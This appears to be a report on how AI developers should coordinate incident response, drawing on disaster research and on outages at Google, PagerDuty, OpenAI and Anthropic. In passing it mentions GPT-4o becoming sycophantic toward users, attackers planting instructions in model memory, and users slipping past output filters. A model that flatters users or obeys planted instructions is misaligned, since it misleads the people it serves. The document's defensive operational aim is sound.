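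The commander left the routine work to people who already did it well, and spent time on the one job that had no owner. Data-centre staff restored grid power by their own procedure, and a storage engineer followed a written procedure to restart the machines that held no customers' virtual machines. The remaining machines were harder because a restart would also have cut off customers who had no problem. No procedure covered this, so the commander assigned one person to coordinate the two teams involved, then found more engineers to write the tools they needed. Google lost 0.000001% of the data on running machines.

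PagerDuty, which sells on-call software, had a similar experience in October 2017, when the servers that keep its machines' clocks in step began to drift. Three teams received separate alerts over about an hour and a half before anyone declared a major incident. Within six minutes of the declaration, the commander had assembled every on-call engineer whose service depended on the clocks. Customers noticed very little, but the work took all night, and commanders and engineers changed every four hours. At 5:33 am the on-call engineer for the servers changed their settings, and within 40 minutes the commander had confirmed with each service's own engineer that the service had recovered.

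This arrangement fails if an owner is asleep, slow or receiving orders from two people. A release owner whose manager wants to keep a new model live may hesitate when the commander asks for a rollback, so the manager has to know in advance that the commander's instruction takes priority. An owner who argued for a launch may also be slow to believe that it went wrong. A time limit helps with both problems. If the owner has not acted within, say, ten minutes, the operations lead makes the change. This only works if the operations lead already has access and has practised using it.

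This arrangement suits incidents in which a release makes a model behave badly. When GPT-4o became sycophantic in April 2025, OpenAI had to change the system prompt, roll back the weights and look into the effect of saved memories. OpenAI did not say in its account how it divided the work, but prompts, model serving and memory often have different experts. A commander could ask for the prompt change first, have the release owner prepare the rollback in the meantime, and have safety reviewers test the old weights with the new prompt. A small incident team would be unlikely to do all of that better than the owners. Most AI incidents are probably like this, so developers should make this arrangement the default.

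### When the two work in parallel

An incident team can also investigate while standing operations continue. The CDC works this way most of the time. It runs a two-year training programme in outbreak investigation that admits 70 to 75 people a year. When a state asks for help with a local outbreak, the agency typically sends only a handful of them, and its other work is barely affected. This arrangement requires few people and can continue for months. It works because the investigators and the agency's other staff are not adjusting the same thing.

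Two groups that share a system can easily undo each other's work. On 22 May 2017 a Google engineer noticed that the company's smart speakers were requesting voice-recognition files far too often, and paused a new release that had reached 25% of users. Colleagues blamed a known bug, obtained a higher limit on requests and resumed the release. The bug accounted for only part of the extra traffic. On 31 May, with the release at 50%, customers reported that their speakers answered every command with an error. The team raised the limit again, the complaints stopped, and the release continued while other engineers were still looking for the cause. It reached all users on Saturday 3 June, and half of their requests failed that weekend.

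Nobody at Google declared an incident, so there was no formal incident team. But some engineers were investigating a fault while others widened the release that contained it, and each temporary fix made it look safe to continue widening it. Google concluded that it should have held the release until it knew the cause. In August 2025, a routine traffic change at Anthropic likewise made an existing fault worse.

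When misuse comes from a few identifiable accounts, abuse investigators can read reports, trace the accounts and block them while other staff keep releasing unrelated features. But the investigators need a freeze on changes to the filter that the users are getting around. If a release changes that filter during the investigation, they may think the abuse has stopped when the users have only changed their phrasing.

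A quality problem with no known cause can start the same way, with a few people comparing complaints against recent changes. Once they need the routine operations team to hold or reverse a release, someone should take command of both groups. Microsoft's three stages for AI incidents suggest when that command can end. Responders try to reduce the active harm within the first hour, then extend their blocks and filters to related cases over the next day. The third stage, repairing the source of the problem, takes longer and may involve work such as retraining a classifier. By that stage, the system's regular owners can usually run the work themselves, including clearing the incident team's list of temporary changes.

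### What disaster research supports

Researchers disagree about how well ICS works. Bailey (2016), in *The Efficacy of Incident Management Teams and Emergent Multi-Organizational Networks*, a dissertation in fire and emergency management, notes that the dispute concerns both the system itself and its uneven application. The two are hard to separate because supporters can always blame a failed response on people who applied the system badly. The main evidence comes from case studies, which show the conditions in which ICS seems to help but cannot measure how much time it saves or how much damage it prevents.

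The most favourable study is Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts's 2001 account of how a fire department used ICS. They built a theory from what they found instead of testing an existing one. They concluded that the department was reliable because it could keep changing its structure without falling into confusion. Firefighters built up the organisation as an incident grew and moved people between roles. Authority over a particular decision could pass to whoever knew most about it, even someone of lower rank. If a plan stopped working, the crews could pull back and reorganise.

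Ansell and Keller quote the study's description of a California wildfire. Three minutes after the first call, about 65 people were on their way. Within 80 minutes there were more than 950, and eventually over 7,000 from 458 fire agencies took part.

An AI developer can move authority from one person to another quite easily, as Google did when Zara gave command to Il-Seong, but the background that made this safe for firefighters is harder to copy. Firefighters train on standard roles and use them often, so a newcomer knows what an operations chief does without asking. A machine-learning researcher who joins an incident may never have heard the term. The study also covered only one department, so it does not show how often less practised organisations do this safely.

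Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006) were more sceptical in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*. (NIMS is the national system through which the US government extended ICS to all kinds of emergency.) They compared the use of ICS in nine disasters that federal urban search-and-rescue teams had attended. ICS worked best when the responders belonged to an existing community, the tasks were routine for them, and few new groups and practices formed during the response. Buck and colleagues called ICS a partial solution and doubted that it would succeed as a plan for every part of every disaster.

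In some of their cases, as Ansell and Keller summarise them, several jurisdictions formed a single command, including at the Oklahoma City bombing and the attack on the Pentagon. Responders at the World Trade Center and after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia never formed one. A single command was more likely when people had trained in ICS and the incident had a clear perimeter.

An ordinary outage at an AI developer meets most of these conditions. The engineers are colleagues who have dealt with outages before, and they know which servers have failed. A new kind of harmful behaviour meets fewer of them, because the task is unfamiliar and nobody knows at first how many conversations it affects. An incident involving an agent that acts on other companies' systems has no clear perimeter. A developer can therefore expect command to work well for outages and should practise the unfamiliar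 cases more.

The third strand of research is about organisations that do not know each other. In *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina*, Moynihan described ICS as a "hierarchical network", a temporary chain of command over normally independent organisations. His follow-up, *The Network Governance of Crisis Response* (2008; journal version 2009), used case studies to examine how the network affects the chain of command. The organisations still struggle to coordinate, they share and dispute authority, and they rely on trust where formal orders carry little weight. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, for example, active-duty troops answered to a federal general while National Guard units answered to state governors.

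Moynihan's findings matter less inside one company, where a chief executive can settle disputes, although two departments of a large developer may barely know each other. They matter a great deal when an incident involves outsiders. AWS cooperated at once when Anthropic asked it to withdraw Fable 5, but a developer that first meets its cloud partner's incident staff during an emergency has had no chance to build trust with them. Unified command may not be available either, since partners and customers have no duty to join it.

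Ansell and Keller's study of the CDC is probably the closest to an AI developer's situation. During the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, the agency had to act quickly while still finding out how the virus spread and how dangerous it was. It began with the standard Incident Command System (ICS) structure, in which technical specialists sit in a unit under planning. That summer it moved the specialists into five task forces that reported directly to the incident manager, and put operations, planning, logistics and finance under a chief of staff. It also added a "Team B" to help check its decisions.

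Early in the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI also needed knowledge more than extra staff. It had to work out what the model was doing, whom it was affecting, and how serious the problem was. In an incident like that, the people who test model behaviour should report directly to the commander, and a Team B could look for evidence that the commander's theory is wrong. The comparison with the pandemic is limited, because local health departments and hospitals did most of the hands-on work then. An AI developer operates its own model, so it cannot treat operations as a support function to the same extent.

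The CDC study also covers only one case. Ansell and Keller placed two researchers at the agency between October and December 2009, after the new structure had formally begun, so their account of the change relies on interviews and documents. They argue that the CDC adapted ICS successfully, but they had no pandemic handled under the old structure to compare it with.

### A permanent team or one assembled for each incident

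A permanent incident team gets regular practice, keeps the procedures current and can start at once. Google warns that skill in managing incidents "atrophies quickly" without constant use. But a permanent team does not run the system every day, so its knowledge of a fast-changing product will go out of date. Other staff may also begin to treat incidents as somebody else's job.

Members of a team assembled for each incident know the current system because they recently built or released it, but they may never have worked together in an emergency, and their ordinary work piles up while they are away. After Hurricane Katrina, the CDC tried to use the Incident Command System (ICS) before its staff had mastered it, which caused confusion. A senior official later told Ansell and Keller that the agency had learned to use ICS, "but it wasn't easy".

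PagerDuty began with a permanent, company-wide incident commander and specific engineers assigned to each service. As it grew to more than 400 employees and dozens of engineering teams, it changed this process, and by 2017 an on-call incident commander brought in the engineers each incident needed. It trains commanders in a weekly exercise called Failure Friday, in which staff deliberately break parts of the system and a trainee runs the response.

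The CDC settled on a similar mixture. A small permanent staff, several of them with military backgrounds, maintains the incident system and trains other employees. When a serious outbreak begins, people from all parts of the agency fill the incident roles, and the permanent staff may step back. In 2009 the head of the CDC's influenza unit became incident manager, so the person in command already knew the subject.

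For most AI developers, this mixture seems better than either extreme. A few permanent incident staff can maintain procedures, test emergency access and run drills, while trained commanders take turns covering every hour of the week. The technical members should come from the teams that own the model, filters, tools and servers. A very small company can do without the permanent staff, but someone still has to own the procedures. Rotation also helps in AI work because responders may spend days reading violent or exploitative material. Microsoft warns that this exhausts people and affects their judgement, and recommends scheduled breaks and structured handovers.

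Permanent experts can also work outside the incident team. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team, as relayed by Dent (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this to both the technology site TNW and the Indian outlet ETV Bharat, saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

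The dispute is partly about what counts as disbanding a team. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the change took place at the end of July and that senior staff in existing teams took over areas such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI does not contest that arrangement. It says its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain, as ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) also records. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when TNW updated its article on 18 August. That day, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI was still using its Preparedness Framework, its policy for grading dangerous capabilities, to assess its upcoming model Astra.

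TNW gives arguments for both a single central team and experts who work beside the engineers. A single team has the whole picture, and outsiders know whom to hold responsible for a decision. But a central team can end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on, and experts who work beside the engineers may find problems sooner. In early August, soon after the reported change, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because of the model's cyber capabilities. TNW says the timing does not prove that the two events are connected.

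Preparedness was not an incident team, so the episode reveals little about how OpenAI commands a response, but it does matter to whoever is in command. If a model starts giving out dangerous biological instructions at three in the morning, the commander needs someone who can judge within minutes how serious they are. The commander could call a single number if the experts were all on one central team, but when they are spread across several teams, each team has to put someone on call.

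## How should an incident team's decisions pass through monitoring, release and rollback?

An incident commander's decision has no effect until someone changes the running system and the change stays in place. Most AI developers already have release and rollback tools that can make these changes, and monitoring that shows their effect. The incident team should normally make its changes through those release and rollback tools, because they check permissions, keep records and work at the scale of the service.

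*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) recommends building incident response into everyday operations. It is the 2025 edition of the main US government guide to incident response, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The guide explains that leaving incident response to a separate team made sense when incidents were fairly rare and staff usually dealt with them in a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months. It no longer gives detailed instructions, because the details change too often and differ too much between organisations, so each developer has to write its own procedure.

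### Eight steps

A reasonable procedure for a deployed model would be:

1. Declare the incident.
2. Name the one person who may change the affected system.
3. Freeze all other changes to it and stop any automatic rollout.
4. Write down which versions are running.
5. Save any evidence that the next action would destroy.
6. Contain the harm with the existing rollback tool or another existing control.
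7. Confirm the effect with a measurement that does not come from that tool.
8. Hand the system back to its usual owners with a list of temporary changes and their expiry dates.

Several people can do the early steps at the same time. If recording versions would delay a rollback while users are being harmed, the rollback should come first.

### Declare, and name one person

Nelson and colleagues recommend setting criteria for an incident in advance and checking new problems against them, with known causes of false alarms in mind. But people should be able to undo their own mistakes without waiting for someone to declare an incident. Google's *Emergency Response* describes an engineer who released a new configuration to the company's anti-abuse infrastructure. The change triggered a bug that made nearly all of Google's public services crash and restart repeatedly. The engineer saw colleagues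 complaining in chat about the internal network and reversed the change within five minutes, still unaware that public services were down. On-call staff declared an incident within ten minutes of the original change. Google attributes the quick reversal partly to luck, because watching those chat channels was not a normal part of releasing a change.

Until someone declares an incident, the person who released a change should be free to reverse it and should tell the on-call engineer immediately. After the declaration, they should ask the incident team before reversing it, because someone may already be working around the change.

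The responsibility chart in the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an industry guide, makes the incident commander accountable for taking a model offline. An AI engineer carries out the order, and the legal team is consulted. Reaching a lawyer at night may take longer than the rollback, so the legal team should agree in advance which actions the incident team can take first and report to them afterwards.

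The commander should put the names of the engineer and a deputy at the top of the shared incident document. According to Google, keeping that document up to date is the commander's most important responsibility. Ideally, the release tool also stops anyone else from changing the affected system.

### Freeze changes and stop the rollout

The freeze should cover the affected system's model, prompts, filters, tool permissions and routing, as well as any software that automatically sends more traffic to a new version. A company-wide freeze is easier to announce, but it delays unrelated repairs and encourages people to look for ways around it.

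Software that adds machines when traffic rises usually has to keep running, because stopping it can cause an outage. But the team needs to check which version the new machines load. If they load the faulty one, the fault will spread each time traffic increases.

Google once had to freeze its automation because it was erasing servers. Staff were shutting down one small server site when a bug put the machines at all such sites worldwide in a queue for disk erasure. On-call engineers disabled all of their team's automation, then stopped or froze other automation and routine maintenance. They moved all the traffic elsewhere within an hour, but the freeze could not restore the erased machines. Rebuilding the first site took three hours, and most of the capacity was back within three days.

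Teams can freeze a release much faster if they have prepared for it. Google advises engineers to ask what their "big red button" is before a major rollout, and to make sure every service they depend on has one. For a model release, the button could be a single command that holds traffic at its current share without removing anything.

### Record versions and save evidence

During a staged rollout, at least two versions of the model run at once, possibly with different prompts or filters. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends logging the model's name and version with its inputs and outputs, and keeping old versions of system prompts and settings. With those logs, staff can see whether the harmful answers all came from the new version, which is the best quick evidence that a rollback will help. They also need the exact text of each harmful answer, since the model may never produce it again.

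The guides differ on whether to copy evidence or contain the harm first. The Coalition for Secure AI tells responders to make forensic copies, including of the weights, before containment. Microsoft puts containment first and investigates in parallel. Microsoft's order is better when users are receiving harmful answers. A rollback usually destroys little evidence, because the withdrawn weights are still in storage.

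Copying evidence first matters when containment would erase it. For models with memory, the Coalition for Secure AI suggests resetting the memory and purging conversation histories, but investigators will want to read any instructions an attacker planted there. Staff can disconnect the memory from the model immediately, copy it, and delete it later.

Security teams sometimes leave an intruder active in a closed-off area to learn more. Nelson and colleagues warn that the intruder could meanwhile gain further access, and they want the legal department to discuss the plan first. Microsoft warns that AI services often log little and delete those logs soon to protect privacy. A developer has to decide how much to keep before an incident happens.

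### Contain the harm and confirm the effect

Rollback is only one of the controls an incident team will need. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) examined incidents at Microsoft and how engineers brought them under control:

- improvised fixes: 22.4%
- rollback: 15.2%
- repairs to settings: 13.0%
- infrastructure fixes, such as adding machines: 12.1%
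- fixes by outside partners or customers: 10.0%
- new code: 7.6%

In one improvised fix, engineers blocked a user who had got around a limit on batch size, then turned on a check that enforced the limit. Teams should be able to make changes like these through the release path, so that they are recorded and can be reversed. The figures show what engineers did, not what would have worked best. Nearly half of the services were still in development or preview, so the mix of actions may differ for a mature product.

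A mitigation can do more damage than the fault it is meant to fix. During a YouTube outage, engineers tried a risky way of shedding load (turning away some requests to protect the rest) and caused a cascading failure. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* concludes that a mitigation's risk should match the severity of the outage. For example, a model flattering its users would not justify shedding half the traffic.

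After the change, staff need to check that it worked. The rollback tool may report success even though it missed a machine, so they can't rely on it alone. They can check the version numbers in live answers and send test conversations from outside the company's network, as a customer would.

The monitoring may have changed during the incident. In Google's disk-erasure incident, the faulty automation also removed the monitoring for the sites it was shutting down, and engineers had to restore the monitoring before they could see how much damage there was.

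User reports are a useful third check. People rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents at Microsoft, against 13.7% for its other cloud services. But an end to complaints doesn't by itself show that the fault is fixed. Complaints about Google's faulty smart speakers stopped when engineers raised the request limit for the devices.

### Hand the system back

Nelson and colleagues suggest grading containment measures by how long they should last. An emergency workaround might have to be removed within hours and a temporary one within two weeks, while some measures become permanent. An AI developer could use the same grades for its list of temporary changes. Each entry should give the change, the reason for it, its owner, its expiry date and what happens on that date.

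Some changes can lapse automatically. A forgotten freeze on unrelated features delays work, so the release tool can lift it without anyone's approval. Blocks on abusive accounts and stricter filter settings should stay until their owner decides to remove them, because the attack may resume once they are gone. They should still have an expiry date, by which the owner must decide whether to keep them. Microsoft considers lists of blocked inputs necessary in an emergency but likely to fail as a permanent defense, because attackers adapt.

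The list might include a system-prompt instruction due for removal in 24 hours, a tighter filter due for review in 14 days, and traffic routed to an older model until a repaired version passes its gates. The usual owner should review the list with the incident team and explicitly accept responsibility for the system. Nelson and colleagues likewise recommend confirming with system owners that a system is working normally again. The commander remains in charge until the owner accepts.

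When the freeze ends, staff should release the waiting changes one at a time, starting with those that do not touch the repaired part. At OpenAI in March 2026, changes that had built up during a pause all ran at once and took servers out of service. Some waiting changes will no longer make sense because they were written for the withdrawn version. Whether that version may ever return is a separate decision.

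### An invented example of freezing first

Suppose a system answers 2 million requests an hour. At minute 0, the developer starts sending 10% of them to a new model version, and 0.5% of that version's answers are harmful. Unless someone intervenes, the release software raises the new version's share to 50% at minute 60. For simplicity, suppose also that the old version gives no harmful answers and a rollback takes effect immediately.

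In the first hour, the new version gives 2,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.005 = 1,000 harmful answers. Once it has half the traffic, it gives 2,000,000 × 0.50 × 0.005 = 5,000 an hour.

| Response | Minutes 0–60 | Minutes 60–90 | Total harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback at minute 30 | 1,000 × 0.5 = 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Rollback at minute 90, no freeze | 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 | 5,000 × 0.5 = 2,500 | 3,500 |
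| Freeze at minute 30, rollback at minute 90 | 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 | 1,000 × 0.5 = 500 | 1,500 |

The freeze prevents 2,000 harmful answers, more than half of the total without it, and the team can use it without knowing the cause. A team that freezes and rolls back at minute 90 allows no more harmful answers than one that rolls back at minute 66 without a freeze (1,000 + 5,000 × 0.1 = 1,500), so freezing gives the team 24 more minutes to investigate.

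But the team that rolls back at minute 30 does much better than either. A freeze only stops the rate of harm from rising, so it is no reason to delay a rollback that the team is ready to make. A freeze at minute 59 would prevent as much harm as one at minute 30, but a freeze at minute 70 would prevent none unless another increase was due.

In practice, rolling back model weights takes time, which makes the freeze more valuable. Suppose the rollback starts at minute 90 and moves traffic back evenly over an hour. With the freeze, users receive another 500 harmful answers during that hour, for a total of 2,000. Without it, they receive another 2,500, for a total of 6,000.

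If the alarm is false, freezing the rollout at minute 30 does little harm beyond delaying the release. The developer can therefore let an on-call engineer freeze a rollout on fairly weak evidence, such as several experienced testers saying that the model seems off, and require somewhat more evidence before a rollback.

If every answer carries a version number, staff can see from the logs within minutes that a rollback has silently failed and the new version is still running. Reviewing random answers is less reliable. With the same numbers, if the new version still gets 10% of traffic, only 0.05% of all answers are harmful. Reviewers who read 600 random answers then have about a 74% chance of finding nothing wrong (0.9995^600 ≈ 0.74). They would have to read about 6,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful answer.

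### When automation reinstalls the bad version

Many release systems keep a record of the version that should be running. Software regularly compares that record with the machines and corrects any difference. Normally, this repairs machines that missed an update. But during an incident, an engineer may remove the new model by hand and see the errors fall, and then the software puts the model back a few minutes later.

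The engineer should therefore change the record as well as the machines, which a good rollback tool does automatically. The team should also mark the bad version as blocked, so no scheduled job can install it, and undo the change in the source files for the next release. It should then wait for the automation to run at least once before calling the rollback complete.

Conflicting versions of a configuration can cause similar problems. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* describes cases in which one version overrode another, so a service used a parameter that the latest version had removed. Configuration updates of all kinds caused 6.4% of the incidents in the study.

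Automation can cause harm when it repeats a request without checking it, as Google's disk-erasure bug shows. The software received two requests to shut down the same site. On the second run, it got an empty list of machines and passed it to a database, which treated the empty list as meaning every machine. Automated rollback needs a check against this kind of error, such as a limit on how many machines it may change without a person's approval.

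### Emergency fixes that skip a gate

A rollback restores a version that has already been through the deployment gates. Virginia ODGA's *AI Incident Response Playbook Template*, written for state agencies, recommends returning to a previously validated version if an error followed a model update. An emergency fix is new, so nobody can rely on earlier checks of it. Google accepts that staff may make an informed decision to bypass standard procedures when everything is broken, but the developer should decide beforehand how much they may bypass.

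The Friday crash at Google shows the danger of trusting a quick judgement about risk. An earlier release of the feature had gone through a thorough canary that did not use one rare configuration keyword. Staff thought a later change was low-risk, so they gave it a lighter canary before sending it everywhere. That change used the keyword and triggered the crash. Tired engineers trying to end an incident are unlikely to judge risk better than those staff did.

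The commander could reasonably waive a week-long A/B test, the full set of benchmarks or the normal release calendar. A sensible minimum would keep these checks:

- A second person reads the change.
- A small share of traffic gets it first, even if only for ten minutes.
- The team has a tested way to undo it.
- Safety reviewers test any safeguard that it might weaken.
- The release tool records who approved it and which checks they skipped.

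A developer can usually restrict or switch off the affected feature while it tests the repair. So even when harm is severe and ten minutes is a long time, it rarely has to choose between an untested fix and continuing harm. The minimum should apply to system prompts too, because text that looks harmless can make a system worse. Anthropic's instruction to keep answers short, for example, made Claude Code worse at programming.

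A ten-minute canary would catch a crash but miss sycophancy. An emergency fix should therefore count as a temporary change, with an expiry date, until it has passed the release gates it skipped. If it fails any of them, its owner should replace or remove it.

Staff will use any emergency route more often than its designers expect. Great Circle's *When declaring an incident becomes everyone’s favorite workaround* describes staff who declare doubtful incidents because that is the easiest way around a deployment freeze. Punishing them hides the problem, so Great Circle recommends a light exception process, with a designated release manager who approves urgent changes and a clear next person to go to. That works well for systems outside the incident, but the incident commander should approve exceptions on the frozen system, because the release manager may not know what the incident team is about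 to change.

### Two incidents on one system

Suppose a model starts giving bad medical advice after an update, and the incident team wants to restore the old weights. Meanwhile, a security team is tightening the output filter because users have found a way past it. Each plan makes sense on its own, but together they put the old model behind a filter that nobody has tested with it. If harmful answers then become less common, neither team will know which change was responsible.

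Google Cloud describes an internal tool that lists every ongoing incident, which would at least help the teams find each other. Nelson and colleagues say that organisations with several incident teams should coordinate them as one body, and that staff should rank incidents by risk instead of taking them in order of arrival. Google allows an overloaded lead to split off sub-incidents, whose leads report to the main lead. Two incidents that begin separately can be joined in the same way.

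Each system should have one operations lead, however many incidents affect it. The commander of the more serious incident decides the order of changes, and the other commander sends requests. If there is time, the operations lead makes one change and measures the result before making the next. If both problems are causing serious harm, it is better to make both changes and work out the causes later.

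### Scheduled releases and changes of shift

A rollback can upset colleagues even when it works. josvisser, a site reliability engineer, recalls ordering the first rollback in one site's ten-year history. Colleagues complained mainly that the release contained many engineers' work, all of which now had to wait a week. Much of the criticism was also about missed deadlines. With smaller, more frequent releases, a rollback would delay fewer people.

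The commander faces more pressure to lift the freeze when customers or the press already expect a launch. The executive who promised the date may argue for an exception, but the freeze should hold while the commander considers the request. Otherwise the person with the most to lose from a delay can end the freeze by objecting to it.

When shifts change, permission to change the system has to pass to the new person along with the role. In Google's example of a well-managed outage, the commander starts looking for replacements at 5 pm, holds a short call with everyone at 5:45 and hands over at 6. An AI team should add to the handover a written list of what it has frozen, which versions are running, which action is under way and which temporary change expires next. The team should avoid handing over during a rollback. If it can't, the outgoing operations lead should stay until the new one has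 confirmed the result.

### Who prevails

These rules cover the common conflicts between an incident team and routine operations. A company could reasonably set some of them differently, but it should decide before an incident.

| Conflict | Who or what prevails | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A scheduled release falls during a freeze | The freeze | The release owner may ask the commander for an exception |
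| Automation reinstalls a withdrawn version | The rollback | The operations lead blocks the version and corrects the release record |
| A release owner's manager objects to a rollback | The commander | The manager may appeal to an executive after the rollback |
| An engineer wants to reverse their own recent change | The engineer before a declaration, the operations lead after it | The engineer reports the reversal immediately |
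| An urgent fix has not passed every gate | The commander for most gates, safety reviewers for safeguards | The minimum checks always apply |
| Investigators want to copy evidence before containment | Containment | Staff copy first if the action would erase the evidence and a restriction can hold the harm meanwhile |
| Two incident teams want different changes | The commander of the more serious incident | One operations lead makes all the changes |
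| Two commanders give orders during a handover | The outgoing commander | The new one takes over on confirming the handover |
| The usual owner wants to remove a temporary filter | The commander before handback, the owner after it | Safety reviewers agree to the removal |

### Rehearse the whole path

Practice rollbacks are the easiest place to start. On a quiet day, the team moves a small share of traffic to the previous model with the matching prompts and filters, confirms the result from the logs, and moves the traffic back. This shows whether the old version still loads and whether the people on call have the right permissions. Drawing on twenty years of outages, Google advises testing recovery mechanisms fully before an emergency.

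A Google exercise shows what can happen when a rollback has not been tested. Engineers planned to block access to one test database out of a hundred to find out which services depended on it. Within minutes, internal and external users could not reach key systems. The engineers stopped the test and tried to reverse the permissions change, but this failed because they had never tried it in a test environment. They restored access by another method, which they had already tested, and everything was working again within an hour. They also forgot to follow the company's incident procedure, which was only a few weeks old. Google now requires engineers to test the rollback thoroughly before any exercise on that scale.

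Unannounced drills test the tools, as announced exercises do, but also whether anyone notices a problem and knows whom to call. An AI developer could run one by sending a small share of staff traffic to a test version that adds a harmless marker phrase to some answers, with monitoring set to treat the phrase as harmful content. It should not serve harmful answers to real users for practice. One or two people should know about the drill and be able to stop it at once, since even Google's carefully reviewed test went wrong.

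O'Brien and colleagues want training to cover unfamiliar behaviour as well as known threats. They also want staff to have general severity thresholds and temporary measures they can use while they investigate. Google staff often train by role-playing a problem that colleagues in another office have already solved, which takes few resources and doesn't require access to the live system.

Each drill should produce four times, all measured from the moment the fault reaches users:

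- Detection: when a member of staff or an alert first identifies a problem.
- Declaration: when someone declares an incident.
- Containment: when the harm stops, or falls to a level set in advance.
- Confirmation: when an independent measurement shows that it has.

Measuring all these times from the same starting point avoids confusion when the order of events changes, as it did when Google's engineer rolled back before anyone had declared an incident. Recording the times separately also shows where to focus effort. In the GPT-4o incident, about three of the five days had passed before OpenAI's staff could see that the model was misbehaving. A rollback twice as fast would have saved about half a day, whereas a sycophancy test before launch might have prevented the incident.

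Few results from such drills have been published. Google's one-hour figure comes from a single test that went wrong, with no comparison. About a year later, Google praised its staff's response to the disk erasure and credited its incident training, but the two failures were too different to show how much the training had helped. At Microsoft, engineers resolved generative-AI incidents faster when they had a troubleshooting guide. This may be partly because companies write guides for problems they already understand.

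For AI systems, the guides mostly recommend exercises without reporting any results. The Coalition for Secure AI advises quarterly discussion exercises and hands-on drills that measure response times. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes an experiment, not yet run, that would compare teams using its warning system with teams working as usual, to see how fast they assess a threat and how widely they adopt the countermeasures. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes current response practices as "fragmented and sometimes improvised" and calls for playbooks tested in operation. For now, a developer's own drill times are probably its best evidence of whether its procedure works.

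## Why does coordination fail?

Even with an incident commander, a written procedure and working rollback tools, a developer's staff can still get in each other's way. An engineer may act on a system that someone else has just changed, or wait for a colleague who doesn't know anyone is waiting. These coordination faults are easy to confuse with measurement faults, where nobody has the information that would reveal the problem.

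A rough way to tell a coordination fault from a measurement gap is to ask whether one engineer who knew everything that anyone in the company knew at the time would have found the problem. If so, the company had a coordination fault. If not, it needed a better measurement, which no chain of command could have supplied. Anthropic's trouble with Claude in August and September 2025 involved both.

### Anthropic's three overlapping faults

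Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers can also use the model through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Each kind of chip needs its own adjustments, so a fault can degrade answers on one kind without affecting the others.

The first fault was in routing. Anthropic had set up some servers for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could read a million tokens at once (a token is a word or part of a word). Some shorter requests began to go to those servers and got worse answers. The routine traffic change of 29 August raised the share of affected Sonnet 4 requests from about 0.8% to 16% in the worst hour. The share was much lower on the cloud platforms, where it peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

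Routing was also "sticky" (follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first), so one user could get poor answers all afternoon while a colleague noticed nothing. According to Anthropic, about 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

The second fault corrupted the output. After a change to the TPU servers, a feature meant to make them faster occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer to a question in English might have Thai characters in the middle, and code could contain obvious syntax errors.

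The third fault surfaced after engineers removed an old workaround. In December 2024 they had found that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable next token when the temperature (the setting for how random the choice is) was zero, and they added the workaround to prevent this. They later found the cause. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so the steps could give different results for which token was the most probable. In late August 2025 they deployed a fix and removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, and that bug now began to affect users.

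| Fault | Began | Models affected | How Anthropic ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Deployed corrected routing on 4 September, which reached its own platform and Vertex AI in full by 16 September and Bedrock by 18 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 (to 28 August), Sonnet 4 (to 2 September) | Rolled back the change on 2 September |
| Token selection | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | Haiku 3.5, possibly some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rolled back the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September, then for Sonnet 4 |

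Engineers never reproduced the third fault on Sonnet 4, but they rolled the change back there as a precaution. This was sensible because they had already seen the same code fail on another model. They also replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation and accepted a small loss of speed.

### Which of these were coordination faults?

Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults mainly because of a measurement problem. The routing fault was hard to detect in its first weeks. Suppose that the wrong type of server lowers Sonnet 4's score on a test from 80% to 70%. If 0.8% of requests go there, the overall score drops by only 0.08 percentage points (0.008 × 10). Testers would need about a million questions to distinguish that drop from chance, using a threshold of two standard errors and assuming they knew the normal score exactly. If 16% of requests go there, the drop is 1.6 points, and testers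 would need about 2,500 questions.

If the testers sort the answers by type of server, however, they need only about 150 from each type to detect the ten-point difference. So a developer can gain more by recording which server produced each answer than by making its tests much longer. Anthropic promised evaluations that more reliably distinguish working systems from broken ones, and continuous quality tests on the systems that serve customers, where a test can detect a routing error.

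User complaints contained the information, but it was hard to use. Three faults caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, which looked like random decline. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

The clearest coordination fault came on 29 August, when complaints jumped on the same day as the traffic change. Anyone who knew about both should at least have suspected a connection. Anthropic says it had no clear way to connect the complaints it saw online with each of its recent changes. Its account doesn't mention separate teams, so different people may have known about the complaints and the change, or the same people may have known about both and missed the link. A list of that day's changes would probably have included several other possible causes.

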